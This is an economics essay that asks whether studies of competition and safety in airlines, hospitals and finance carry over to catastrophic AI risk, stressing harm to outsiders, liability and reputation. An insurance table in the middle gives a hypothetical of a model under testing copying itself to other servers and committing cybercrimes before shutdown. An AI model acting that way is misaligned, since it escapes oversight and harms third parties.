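# Does Evidence on Competition and Safety in Other Industries Apply to Catastrophic AI Risk?

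## The claim and the terms it rests on

Economists have long asked whether competition makes products safer or more dangerous. A typical study takes one industry and compares the accidents, deaths or defects in markets that a few firms dominate with those in markets that many firms share. Economists call the first kind of market *concentrated*, and they often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the firms' market shares. Four equal firms give 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and a monopolist gives 1. As concentration rises, safety improves in some industries and worsens in others.

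People now cite this work in arguments over how many companies should build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They are worried about catastrophic AI risk, the chance that an AI system causes mass death or comparable damage. The extreme case is human extinction or permanent collapse, which writers on the subject call existential risk. No such catastrophe has happened, so nobody can compare its frequency in concentrated and competitive AI markets, and people use evidence from other industries instead. They argue that if concentration made another industry safer or more dangerous, we should expect it to do the same to AI. Using a finding from one industry to predict what would happen in another is a *transfer*.

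The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, explicitly applies evidence from other fields to AI. It argues from theory that high fixed costs, low marginal costs and network effects (a product gains value as more people use it) tend to create competitive pressure that discourages spending on safety, and that the market for general-purpose AI has all of these features. The report acknowledges that direct studies of safety investment in AI are lacking, but holds that theory and "empirical studies in other fields suggest cause for concern". It adds that a developer that releases risky models may lose its users' trust over the longer run, and that this prospect could push it toward more care than the short-term pressures suggest.

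### Fewer developers, or more

Both sides of the argument over market structure can use this inference. Those who want few developers point out that a firm with comfortable profits has the money to be careful and a lot to lose, while competition among many firms rewards haste. The worry about haste predates the current market. Dafoe (2020), in *AI governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warned that developers who think they are in a winner-take-all race have a strong incentive to cut corners. Formal race models, such as the one in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, now lead to a similar warning.

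The economists Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek brought market structure into the discussion with *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023). The paper covers foundation models, the large AI models that other firms adapt to particular uses, and focuses on ordinary antitrust concerns: high prices, barriers to entry, and one company's power spreading into neighbouring markets. But its summary also includes an argument for concentration. Concentration may let producers "better internalize any potential safety risks", including accidents and malicious use, because competitive pressure might lead them to deploy faster and spend less on safety research.

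To "internalize" a cost normally means to bear it, but the reason Vipra and Korinek give is that a sole developer, without rivals, has more time to be careful. Having more time doesn't automatically make the developer pay for losses among people who never dealt with it. Their argument may still be right about haste, but it gives no reason to think that a monopolist would count outsiders' losses as its own.

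In the body of the 2023 paper, Vipra and Korinek also describe a scenario in which concentration raises risk. A dominant firm accumulates money faster and can use its bargaining power over suppliers of chips and talent, so it reaches more powerful models sooner. A more capable model with more uses has more ways to malfunction. When Korinek and Vipra (2024) revised the paper for the journal *Economic Policy*, they discussed the two dangers together, added that concentration may weaken the incentive to take precautions, and acknowledged that a monopoly held by a responsible firm might make progress more controlled. That last point depends on which firm holds the monopoly, so no study of market shares can settle it.

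The market also changed. The 2024 draft of *Concentrating intelligence* attributes 69 percent of 2023 spending on generative AI to OpenAI's models. The abstract of the published version (Korinek and Vipra, 2025) describes "fierce competition among the leading players", alongside economies of scale that may still produce a more concentrated market. A policy argument that starts from the premise that AI is concentrated therefore needs to specify the period it describes.

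Those who want more competition argue instead that firms with rivals must win customers, customers dislike dangerous products, and a monopolist can let quality slide. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) gives them a formal model. In it, a provider sells access to an AI model to businesses further down the supply chain. These businesses bear safety-related costs, so they will pay more for a safer model, and the provider invests in safety to charge them more. Competition among the businesses generally raises that investment. Citing this result to argue for more AI developers would stretch it, because the competition is among the developer's customers. The paper's conclusion leaves the case of several competing providers to an appendix and further work.

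A separate argument for having more developers does not depend on any claim about incentives. When hospitals, banks and schools all use the same model, one fault can spread to all of them. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the problems of relying on a small number of models. Because this argument concerns how far a failure spreads, studies of how carefully firms behave provide little evidence for or against it.

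### The objection

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, business customers pay for safe models because unsafe ones harm them. In most of the studies from other industries, whatever their results, the customer is also the one at risk. Airlines and hospitals are the usual examples. The passenger or patient has good reason to care about safety and can sometimes go elsewhere.

An AI catastrophe would mainly harm people other than the developer and its customers. If a model helped someone release a pathogen, nearly all of the dead would have had no contract with the developer and no subscription to cancel. The developer's customers might have been happy with the product until then.

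*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) uses a self-driving car to illustrate the difference between harm to buyers and harm to others. Law and economics scholars generally accept that market forces give companies a reason to make their products safe for buyers. But a failure in a self-driving car can also injure pedestrians and other drivers, and the paper predicts that companies will underinvest in preventing this kind of harm. It also gives the example of facial recognition, where a company might prefer a system that nobody can misuse but still find that safeguards cost more than they bring in, if no court or regulator holds it accountable for the misuse.

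Bengio and colleagues treat the problem as a market failure. They argue that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. For example, when people use an AI system to make non-consensual intimate imagery, the victims suffer the psychological and social harm. The developer's costs are therefore lower than the product's total cost to society, though Bengio and colleagues do not estimate by how much. They add that competition makes the problem worse, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. They leave open whether existing liability law is adequate.

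Even a perfect legal system could not hold AI developers liable for human extinction, because nobody would be left to enforce the law. An anonymous respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, made this point and added that developers stand to gain trillions of dollars from AI that can automate the economy. This is one person's comment, but the point about liability is hard to dispute.

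The studies from other industries still have value, but their results depend on a mechanism, often pressure from worried customers. Anyone applying them to AI has to show that this mechanism, or a substitute, is present there.

### Who suffers and who pays

A few terms do most of the work in what follows, and it helps to attach each to something ordinary.

*Customer harm* is harm to the person who bought the product, as when a car's brakes fail and the owner breaks a leg. *Third-party harm*, or harm to outsiders, is harm to someone who has no dealings with the firm, such as a pedestrian the car hits. An *externality* is a cost that the firm does not pay and its prices do not reflect, as when solvent from a dry cleaner seeps into the neighbour's well and the price of cleaning a shirt stays the same. Third-party harm and externalities overlap but are not identical. If a court makes the dry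 cleaner pay for a new well, the neighbour is still a third party, but the cost is no longer external.

*Rents* are profits above what a firm needs to stay in business. The only petrol station on a long desert road, for example, earns rents. They matter here because a firm that earns rents has more to lose from a disaster that closes it.

A firm's *reputational penalty* for causing harm is the value it loses beyond fines, damages and clean-up costs. If a restaurant gives a table of diners food poisoning, it pays their medical bills and a fine, and then it loses bookings. The reputational penalty is the loss from those bookings. In this case, the people who stay away are the same people the restaurant could make ill.

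*Liability* is the legal duty to pay for harm. For example, a plumber who floods the flat below must pay to repair the ceiling. If he burns down a $400,000 house and his van, tools and savings are worth $30,000, he is *judgment-proof*, meaning he cannot pay the full damages. The other $370,000 makes no difference to his own finances. Large companies can also be judgment-proof if the accident is big enough.

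A risk is *insurable* when an insurer can work out a premium for it and can pay the claims. A fire insurer can work out a premium because a fairly steady fraction of houses burns every year, and it can pay the claims because no single house will ruin it.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) sorts accidents by who suffers and by how large and frequent the harm is, and gives an AI case for each combination. The article ends by recommending a form of compulsory insurance for major AI developers, and Trout works for an insurance business, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. He states that the company did not fund the research, which had support from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative. The classification draws on standard accident law and doesn't depend on his recommendation.

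| | Customers suffer | Outsiders suffer |
|---|---|---|
| **Small and frequent** | A power tool without a safety feature injures its user. AI case: a consumer follows a model's faulty advice and comes to minor harm. | A waste facility regularly leaks small amounts of toxins. AI case: a model reproduces a third party's copyrighted material. |
| **Large and rare (over $100 million)** | A manufacturing defect causes a fatal plane crash. AI case: a firm uses another firm's AI coding agent, which puts a bug into a core technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns. | A nuclear reactor melts down, or an oil rig spills. AI case: a model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. |

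According to Trout, market forces discipline firms most in the left-hand column, because customers who expect harm will pay less for the product. Liability has to provide much more of the discipline in the right-hand column. Catastrophic AI risk belongs in the bottom-right box, though that box covers everything from a $100 million oil spill to the end of civilization. Trout limits the table to accidents and excludes deliberate attacks, since attackers can't insure themselves against their own crimes. This report still places a developer whose model helps a terrorist in the bottom-right box, because the victims are strangers to the developer.

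### The firm's choice in symbols

A little algebra shows where a study from another industry could bear on that box and where it couldn't. Suppose a developer spends *s* dollars on safety. Its revenue is *R*(*s*), which rises with *s* if customers will pay for safety. The probability of a catastrophe is *p*(*s*), which falls as *s* rises. If the catastrophe happens, the firm loses *L*, and *L* includes everything that hits the firm itself: damages it actually pays, departed customers, the future profits it would have earned. The firm chooses *s* to maximize

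*R*(*s*) − *s* − *p*(*s*)*L*.

It keeps spending as long as the next dollar brings back more than a dollar, and (assuming that each dollar achieves a little less than the one before) it stops where

*R*′(*s*) + [−*p*′(*s*)]*L* = 1.

The first term is the extra revenue from one more dollar of safety. The second is the fall in the firm's own expected loss.

Society also counts *H*, the harm to outsiders that nobody makes the firm pay for. If we let revenue stand in for what customers gain from the product, which is crude but good enough here, society would want the firm to go on until

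*R*′(*s*) + [−*p*′(*s*)](*L* + *H*) = 1.

The two conditions differ only by *H*. The *internalized share*, *L*/(*L* + *H*), is the fraction of the total loss that the firm bears. If customers are indifferent to this sort of safety, *R*′(*s*) = 0 and the firm stops spending where −*p*′(*s*) = 1/*L*. At that point, one more dollar spent on safety would still reduce the total expected loss by (*L* + *H*)/*L* dollars, the reciprocal of the internalized share, so the firm forgoes a larger reduction when its share is smaller.

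*H* does not appear in the firm's own condition, so making a potential catastrophe worse for outsiders, with everything else the same, does not change the firm's spending. This hardly matters in an industry where *H* is close to zero, and a study of such an industry that finds safer firms in concentrated markets may simply have found that concentration raises *R*′(*s*) or *L*. If concentration also raises either of them for AI developers, they too will spend more on safety, and the direction of the finding carries over. Whether they spend anywhere near enough depends on *H*, and the original study does not address that question.

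The algebra does not include rivals, so racing needs a separate treatment. It also has a single *s*, whereas real developers buy many kinds of safety, and a filter that stops a chatbot from insulting people may please customers without changing *p*. Still, it lets us ask whether each channel through which concentration could matter would raise *R*′(*s*) or *L* for an AI developer facing a catastrophe that would harm strangers. Fear of losing customers works through *R*′(*s*), provided that the safety they pay for also lowers *p*. Higher profits work through *L* because the firm has more to lose, and courts and insurers also work through *L* when they can make the firm pay.

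## Record what a study measured and why safety changed

A study's abstract usually states whether safety was better or worse with more competition, for example that fewer patients died where hospitals competed. To judge whether the same would be true for an AI developer, a reader needs to look in the rest of the paper for the answers to five questions.

1. What varied? Researchers may compare markets with different numbers of firms, firms with different profits, or periods with different rules for setting prices.
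2. What outcome did they count?
3. Who got hurt?
4. Could those people see the risk beforehand?
5. What made the firm respond? It may have feared losing customers, run short of cash, or obeyed a regulator.

The last question is usually the hardest to answer, because researchers can often tell that safety changed but not why. The examples of airlines and hospitals show how much the answers matter.

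### Airlines

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin the year before (the share of revenue left after operating expenses, before interest and taxes). Using the earlier year keeps the cost of a crash from lowering the profit figure used to explain it. She also adjusted for the year, the length of flights, the airline's experience, the share of its departures that were foreign, and whether it flew in Alaska, where accident rates were about three and a half times as high.

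In Rose's model, an airline's expected number of accidents equals its departures multiplied by a rate, exp(*b* × margin + other factors). Her main estimate of *b* is −0.969, so each extra percentage point of margin goes with roughly 1 percent fewer accidents. A 7.6-point increase in margin, which is a typical swing, would lower an airline's rate from 3.42 accidents per million departures to 3.17. The standard error is 0.537, so the estimate is 1.8 standard errors from zero, which on its own is suggestive rather than firm evidence. But when Rose compared each airline only with its own long-run average, the effect became larger and more precise. This counts against the idea that margin and safety are linked only because some airlines have good managers who deliver both.

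The study examined variation in profit, and its model does not include the number of competitors. The outcome was accidents, mostly non-fatal, that caused death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. The average airline had 1.35 of these a year but a fatal one only about every six years. Rose combined fatal and non-fatal accidents because fatal crashes were too rare to analyse well alone, which is a reason for caution when using accident counts to learn about catastrophes. The people at risk were mainly passengers and crew.

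Rose offers several explanations for why the airlines responded. An unprofitable airline may lack the cash for maintenance and training. If it is near bankruptcy, its owners may gamble because limited liability caps what they can lose. A good reputation may also be worth less to an unprofitable airline. Rose says her data are not strong enough to tell these explanations apart.

That gap is a serious problem when applying the evidence to AI. Suppose a firm wants to spend *s*\* on safety but has less than that available. Higher profits would then improve safety until spending reached *s*\*, but not beyond that point. A developer short of money might therefore become safer as it became more profitable, even if every potential victim were a stranger. If reputation was the cause instead, higher profits would make the developer safer only if somebody's reaction to the danger would cost it money.

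When each airline was compared with its own average, a profit margin five points higher went with about 14 percent fewer accidents at small carriers but had no clear effect at the largest. The accident data were too thin to establish that the two groups differed. Reports of hazards that stopped short of an accident, from 26 carriers between 1981 and 1986, showed a clear difference. One more point of margin went with 4 to 8 percent fewer reports at small carriers, but with more reports at the largest. Rose suggests that large airlines may find outside money more easily, have better-known safety records, or face closer inspection. If access to outside money is the reason, a well-funded AI developer resembles the large carriers, where higher margins had no clear effect on accidents.

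Safety may not rise steadily with profit. According to Brigham Young University, a later analysis of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that they were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10 percent deviation from an airline's profit goal was associated with a 7 percent lower likelihood of an accident. A shortage of cash alone would not produce that pattern.

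If concern for reputation makes airlines safer, they should lose customers after a crash. Insurance covers most of the direct costs of a crash but not lost demand, so Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, measured what happened to ticket sales and share prices. According to Rose's (1991) review, *Fear of Flying?*, they examined 74 fatal accidents between 1962 and 1985. After the 62 accidents with passengers on board, the airline's shares fell by about 1.3 percent on the first trading day and 1.5 percent over two. The average loss was around $12 million in 1990 dollars, or $120,000 per death if a crash kills 100 people.

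Borenstein and Zimmerman found virtually no loss of demand after crashes while the government still regulated fares and routes. For 13 crashes after deregulation in 1978, they estimated a loss of 10 to 15 percent of one month's traffic, spread over four months and barely distinguishable from chance. A loss that size would still mean more than $100 million in lost revenue per crash, far more than shareholders lost, and Rose finds the two figures hard to reconcile. Share prices also fall because insurance premiums rise, which accounted for a third to a half of the drop in a separate study of crashes that involved pilot error.

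### Hospitals

The hospital studies compare deaths among patients whose hospitals faced different numbers of rivals. *Is Hospital Competition Socially Wasteful?* (Kessler and McClellan 1999), a working paper published as an article in 2000, studied elderly Americans living outside rural areas who entered hospital with a new heart attack in 1985, 1988, 1991 or 1994. Medicare, the public insurance program for the elderly, paid for their care.

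The researchers measured competition by predicting each patient's choice of hospital from travel distance and other characteristics, then calculating market concentration from those predictions. They did not use patients' actual choices because a good hospital attracts patients from far away, which makes its market look larger and more competitive than it is. They then followed changes within the same zip codes over time.

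Before 1991, patients in the areas with the least hospital competition cost less to treat but may have died more often, so any benefit from competition came with higher spending. From 1991, spending was 8 percent higher in the least competitive quarter of areas than in the most competitive quarter, and the share of patients who died within a year was 1.46 percentage points higher. The usual measure of concentration, which relies on patients' actual choices, would have made competition appear to raise costs in both periods. Kessler and McClellan attribute part of the change to the spread of health maintenance organizations, insurers that bargain with hospitals over prices and practice.

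Hospital reforms in England twice created something close to an experiment on the same question. From 1991, local health authorities bought care from competing hospitals at negotiated prices. Propper, Burgess and Gossage, in *Competition and quality*, found that heart-attack patients died more often where competition was stronger. As their 2003 working paper of the same name explains, they counted the hospitals within 30 minutes' drive and used changes in government policy, which promoted competition until 1995, then played it down, and discouraged it after 1997. Waiting times, which buyers could see, got shorter, but nobody outside a hospital could look up its death rate before 1999, as Propper, Burgess and Green note in *Does Competition between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?* (2000).

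In 2006 the government tried again with different rules. It fixed the price of nearly every treatment and required family doctors to offer patients a choice of five providers. A booking system showed waiting times, and a website later added death rates adjusted for how ill the patients were. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2010), the working paper version of a 2013 article, compared 162 hospitals before and after the change, with about 68,000 discharges per hospital per year. Death rates had been higher in less concentrated markets, where competition was more feasible, but after the reform they were lower there than in more concentrated markets. Patients in the less concentrated markets also went home sooner, at the same cost.

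Competition can improve or worsen safety, depending on whether hospitals compete on quality or price, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the government pays £5,000 for a treatment that costs £4,000, and a hospital is considering a specialist team at £50,000 a year. An isolated hospital might attract 10 more patients with the team and earn £10,000 from them, so it doesn't hire the team. A hospital with four rivals nearby might attract 80 more and earn £80,000, so it does. But if buyers negotiate the price and can't see death rates, a hospital with 1,000 patients can drop the team, cut its price by £50 per patient and win the contract from a rival. The isolated hospital has no rival to undercut, so it may as well keep the team.

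| Study | What varied | Outcome counted | Who got hurt, and what they could see | What made the firm respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | Airline's profit the year before | Accidents, mostly non-fatal | Mainly passengers, who could barely judge safety | Cash, limited liability or reputation; the data cannot separate them |
| Borenstein and Zimmerman | Whether the airline had just had a fatal crash | Demand and share price | Passengers, who could learn of the crash | Not observed; they measured the penalty only |
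| Kessler and McClellan | Predicted concentration, 1985–94 | Deaths within a year; spending | Heart-attack patients | Partly pressure from insurers |
| Propper and colleagues | Nearby rivals, with negotiated prices | Heart-attack deaths; waiting times | Patients; waits visible, deaths hidden | Probably contracts won on price |
| Gaynor and colleagues | Concentration, before and after prices were fixed | Deaths, length of stay, spending | Patients, who got a choice and more information | Probably income lost when patients went elsewhere |

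The English reform changed prices, choice and information at about the same time, and also gave successful hospitals more financial freedom, so no one can tell from these results how much each change contributed. Fixed prices also don't guarantee that competition will improve safety. Gaynor and colleagues report a study of the Los Angeles area in which Medicare patients with heart attacks or pneumonia died more often in less concentrated markets, and another study that found no effect on deaths. In theory, a hospital has a reason to want one more patient only if the fixed price exceeds the cost of treating that patient. Bevan and Skellern, writing in the *BMJ*, questioned whether the English studies supported the government's later plans to extend competition.

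The outcome is also odd because a person having a heart attack does not compare hospitals' death rates. If competition saved these patients, it probably did so because hospitals trying to attract people who could choose improved the staff, equipment or management that all patients shared. This explanation involves more steps than customers punishing bad hospitals, so it could fail at more points.

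Because the effect of competition changed sign when the rules changed, the lesson that might carry over to another industry is that rivals compete on quality when the price is fixed above cost and buyers can see quality and switch sellers.

### The customer a firm wants to please

In *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975), the economist Michael Spence explained why even a market with good information may produce the wrong amount of quality. A monopolist charges everyone the same price, so it cares what an improvement is worth to the marginal customer, the one only just willing to buy. Other customers may value the improvement far more or far less, but the firm can't raise the price beyond what the marginal customer will pay without losing that customer.

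Let *P*(*q*, *s*) be the price at which *q* customers buy when the firm spends *s* on safety. Revenue is *qP*(*q*, *s*). With the number of customers held fixed, and leaving aside the firm's own losses from an accident, it stops spending where

*q* × (the marginal customer's extra willingness to pay) = 1.

If we count only what customers gain, it should stop where

*q* × (the *average* customer's extra willingness to pay) = 1.

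Suppose a firm has 1,000 customers and is considering a safety feature that costs $20,000. If the average customer values the feature at $30 and the marginal customer at $10, the firm can raise its revenue by only $10,000, so it leaves the feature out even though customers as a group would gain $30,000. If the average customer instead values it at $10 and the marginal customer at $30, the firm installs the feature even though it costs more than it is worth to customers.

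A monopolist risks losing only customers who would go without its product. A firm with rivals also risks losing customers who would never go without the product but would happily switch. Competition raises safety if these customers are cautious, but may lower it if they mainly want a low price. The hospital evidence fits this loosely. In *The Effects of Competition on Variation in the Quality and Cost*, Kessler and Geppert assumed that sicker heart-attack patients value quality more than healthier ones. The sicker patients had higher mortality in highly concentrated markets than in less concentrated ones, while the healthier patients fared about the same in both.

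In all these cases, customers who switch change their own risk, as a passenger does by choosing a safer airline. Suppose instead that a catastrophe could kill anyone, whichever AI model they use and even if they use none, and that a precaution by one developer would lower the yearly chance of it by 1 in 100,000. If each of the developer's million customers would pay $100 a year for that reduction, together they value it at $100 million a year. But if the developer takes the precaution, a customer gets the full benefit even after cancelling her subscription. If it doesn't, switching to a more careful rival barely protects her, because one customer in a million has almost no influence on what the developer does.

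A self-interested customer, whether marginal or average, will therefore pay approximately nothing extra for the precaution, so the gap Spence identified between their valuations is approximately zero. The firm's extra revenue is *q* × 0 whether there is one developer or twenty, because more competition for customers can't amplify a preference that doesn't affect what they buy.

This reasoning applies even to customers who would die in the catastrophe, because the harm would not come through their purchase. When recording who got hurt in a study, it is worth adding whether those people would have been safer had they bought elsewhere. Some buyers do pay for safety out of conscience, and a government department may be large enough to change a developer's behaviour alone, but these exceptions need separate evidence.

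### When buyers cannot see the danger

Economic theory gives no general answer on whether competition makes products safer, but in a simple case it has no effect. Suppose a $3 part reduces the expected cost of injuries from each power drill by $5. If buyers know this, they will pay $5 more for the drill, so any seller gains by fitting the part. If buyers don't know but courts make the seller pay for injuries, the seller saves $5 and still gains by fitting it. As long as all buyers face the same expected harm and total harm rises in proportion to sales, the number of sellers affects the price and quantity of drills but not the safety of each one.

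Without the buyers' knowledge or the seller's liability, the part costs $3 and earns the seller nothing. In their review of the theory of market structure, liability and product safety, Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum show how much the results depend on what buyers know and how the law divides the loss. So a theoretical paper needs the same five questions as a statistical one.

A firm may make its products safe to protect its reputation, even if buyers can't inspect them. Yongmin Chen and Xinyu Hua analysed that case in their 2017 paper *Competition, Product Safety, and Product Liability*. When rival products become more alike, prices fall. A good reputation then brings in less profit, so the law has to make firms pay a larger share of the harm to keep them careful. Adding more firms has a less predictable effect. Each firm has less reputation to protect, but with fewer customers it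 saves less by skimping on safety. The best level of liability can rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, as the number of competitors grows.

For example, a firm with 1,000 customers and a yearly profit of $20 on each can save $5 per customer by skimping on safety, but loses a year's profit if customers find out. It weighs a $5,000 saving against a $20,000 loss. If four firms split the market equally and earn the same profit per customer, each weighs $1,250 against $5,000, which is the same ratio. If competition also cuts the profit to $4 per customer, each firm weighs $1,250 against $1,000 and skimps. The firms skimp because profit per customer fell, which can't be seen from the number of firms alone.

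In Chen and Hua's paper, the people harmed are consumers, and a firm that harms them risks losing their later purchases. In the catastrophe described above, a firm faces that risk only if its customers react to harm suffered by others.

### Comparing the two settings

Daniel Steel's *Across the Boundaries* (2008) addresses a circularity in applying a study's findings to a new setting. To know that a cause works the same way there, it seems that we must study the new setting, but once we have, we no longer need the original study. Steel proposes tracing the mechanism where we know it well, then comparing the two settings only at the stages where they are most likely to differ.

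One of his examples is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that causes liver cancer in rats but hardly affects mice. To infer its effect on people, toxicologists only had to compare how the liver processes the poison in each species. In this respect, people resembled rats more than mice.

Steel argues that differences at an early stage of a mechanism should leave traces at later stages, so one comparison near the end may make several earlier ones unnecessary. For catastrophic AI risk, the final stage is deaths that have not occurred, so researchers have to compare a middle stage, such as what customers do or what the developer spends.

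In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie focus on the other conditions a policy needs in order to work, which they call *support factors*. A nutrition program in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu gave out food and taught mothers about feeding children, and it appeared to work. A similar program in Bangladesh achieved little. Men there often did the shopping and mothers-in-law controlled the food, so teaching mothers did not change what children ate. The Tamil Nadu program's success depended on mothers deciding about meals, which a table of average effects would not show.

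We can apply both ideas to the English reform of 2006. The probable mechanism goes like this:

- The government fixes a price above the cost of treatment.
- Patients and their doctors learn which hospitals are better.
- Some of them go elsewhere.
- The hospital they avoid loses income.
- Its managers improve care.
- Fewer patients die.

An AI developer differs from a hospital at several of these stages. For example, no government fixes the price of an AI subscription. But the stage most likely to fail is the one where customers switch providers, because switching doesn't reduce a customer's own exposure to a catastrophe. There is little point in arguing over whether AI prices are similar enough to hospital tariffs unless someone shows that large customers choose developers by their precautions against catastrophe.

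If a shortage of cash explains Rose's result in the airline study, the relevant comparison is instead with the developer's budget, and whether the developer wants to do safety work that it cannot afford. A reader can investigate that without a theory about customers.

If a step in the hospital study's causal explanation doesn't hold for AI, we can't use the study as evidence about AI, but competition may still affect AI safety by making firms rush or by changing what they stand to lose.

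### Mistakes this catches

The most common mistake is to treat profit as if it were market concentration. Rose found that less profitable airlines have more accidents, but this doesn't show that competition made flying more dangerous by lowering profits. She explicitly declines to draw a conclusion for or against deregulation from her result, because that would take further estimates, including one of how deregulation affected profits. Her *Fear of Flying?* reports that total accidents per million flights fell by 54 percent between the decade before deregulation and the decade after. The rate had already been falling for years, so this doesn't prove that competition helped, either.

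The choice of outcome can reverse a finding about safety. Between 1979 and 1986, passengers on a group of airlines that entered the American market after 1978 faced a risk of death of 1 in 870,000 flights, against 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines. A different study, which counted all accidents, put the entrants' rate at roughly half that of established carriers. Studies define "entrant" differently, and only 3 of the 19 entrants in the first comparison had any passenger deaths. Fatal accidents are the relevant outcome for someone interested in catastrophes, but a single crash can transform an airline's fatal accident record.

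A company's share price can fall after an accident even if customers don't avoid its product. In May 1979 a DC-10 crashed in Chicago and killed 273 people. McDonnell Douglas, which built the aircraft, lost about 10 percent of its market value within four days and another 10 percent when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, grounded every DC-10. A comparison of 18 routes six months before and after the crash found no systematic change in how many travellers flew on DC-10s. Rose points out that investors may have been reacting to the regulator, which could force the company to redesign its aircraft. Anyone citing this crash as evidence that markets punish unsafe firms in another industry should check whether that industry has a regulator with similar powers.

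Weak customer reactions to crashes don't show that reputation has no effect on safety. Flying always carries some risk, so passengers may learn little from one crash about whether an airline has become careless. They might keep flying with an airline after one accident but leave if they caught it cutting corners. If airlines know this, they stay careful, and nobody ever sees passengers leave. As Rose notes, the weak reactions in the data are consistent with reputation working extremely well or hardly at all.

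## Check whether harm to outsiders costs a firm its customers

Customers of a factory that poisons a river have little personal reason to stop buying from it unless they live beside the river. Before applying a finding about reputation to catastrophic AI risk, we therefore need to know whether customers leave firms that harm other people. Economists have studied this for decades, mainly by tracking share prices after news of illegal pollution or financial misconduct. On average, they find no clear reputational penalty when the victims are outsiders, although their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest one.

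### Why the threat of leaving keeps quality up

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, argue that repeat business can make a firm keep its promises only if buyers pay a price above cost and stop buying if the firm cheats. The firm keeps its promises as long as the future profits it would lose are worth more than the money it would save by cheating.

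Suppose a bottle of vitamin pills costs $10 to make properly and $6 to make badly, and buyers can't tell which they have until they have taken the pills. Each customer buys one bottle a year. At a price of $10, an honest firm earns nothing, while a dishonest one makes $4 on every bottle before its customers leave, so no firm has a reason to be honest. At $10.40, an honest firm earns 40 cents per customer per year. If the interest rate is 10 percent, 40 cents a year from next year onwards is worth $4 today, which is what the firm would save by cheating once, so honesty is more profitable at any price above $10.40.

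The premium over cost must therefore be at least $0.40, the interest rate (0.10) times the saving ($4). Klein and Leffler note that this generally means a higher price than under perfect competition.

The price can stay above the $10 cost even where any firm may enter the market, as Shapiro (1983) explained in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*. Buyers have no reason to trust a newcomer, so it has to sell pills that cost $10 to make at the $6 price of bad ones until buyers learn that its pills are good. It loses $4 per customer in the first year, and the later premium of 40 cents a year just makes up for that loss.

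In this example, every cheated buyer notices and leaves. Precautions against accidents work differently, because a firm that skips one for a year will often have no accident and nobody will find out. Even after an accident, some customers may stay. Let *f* be the chance that skipping the precaution causes an accident that customers hear about, and *d* the share of customers who then leave for good. The premium now has to be at least

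(interest rate × saving) / (*f* × *d*).

The table keeps the interest rate at 10 percent and the saving at $4 per customer.

| Chance of an accident that customers hear about | Share of customers who leave | Premium needed per customer per year |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | All | $0.40 |
| 1 in 100 | All | $40 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 | $800 |
| Any | None | No premium is enough |

In the second row, deterring a rare accident takes a premium a hundred times as large, even when the customers are the victims and all of them leave. The last row matters most for harm to outsiders.

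Competition affects this calculation in two opposing ways. With fewer rivals, a firm can charge a larger premium and has more to lose when customers leave. But its customers also have fewer places to go, so *d* is likely to be smaller. A study that finds safer products in concentrated markets may have found that the first effect was stronger in that industry. Since the premium is multiplied by *d*, though, raising it does nothing for safety if customers don't react at all. (A disaster that bankrupts the firm also destroys its future profits, but no customer has to react for that to happen.)

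### Separating reputation from the legal bill

When news of misconduct breaks, the firm's share price usually falls, partly because investors expect fines and compensation. Economists separate these legal costs from the reputational penalty, which is what the firm will lose because others now trade with it on worse terms. They first estimate how the firm's shares normally move with the stock market, then measure the abnormal return, which is how far the return around the announcement departed from that pattern. They then subtract the legal costs from the resulting loss in the firm's value to estimate the reputational penalty. This estimate includes losses from lenders who charge more interest and employees who ask for higher pay, as well as from departing customers.

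It is hard to know what legal costs investors expected. In the United States, news of an investigation may come years before the fine, and private lawsuits may follow. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, avoided much of this problem by using British cases. Until early 2011, Britain's financial regulator and the London Stock Exchange normally announced a case only after finishing it, and the announcement gave the fine and any compensation. Investors in Britain also hardly ever sued over such matters.

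Armour and colleagues started with 341 announcements from 2001 to January 2011, of which 83 concerned publicly traded companies or their subsidiaries. They removed cases where the news had leaked, the compensation was unknown, the firm had changed hands or other news about it came out at the same time, which left 40. In 26 cases the firm had harmed its customers or investors, for example by selling unsuitable mortgage products. In the other 14 it had harmed outsiders, for example by failing to check for money laundering or to report its trades.

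When the victims were customers or investors, the firm's shares fell 2.62 percent more than expected over three days. Fines and compensation accounted for 0.31 percent of the firm's value, and the remaining 2.31 percent was the reputational penalty. When the victims were outsiders, shares rose by 0.24 percent, which is indistinguishable from no change, even though the average fine was larger relative to the firm's value.

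The abstract of the published version, *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), reports reputational losses nearly nine times the size of fines. This figure is an average over all 40 cases, including those where outsiders were harmed, and it excludes the compensation firms had to pay. The losses were about five times fines and compensation combined.

Armour and colleagues also checked whether share prices fell just because investors expected firms to lose the profits from the forbidden activity. If so, shares should have fallen further after clearly profitable misconduct, such as mis-selling, than after other misconduct, such as a late announcement to the stock market. They found no such difference. Larger firms lost a smaller percentage of their value, although this result weakened in some of their checks.

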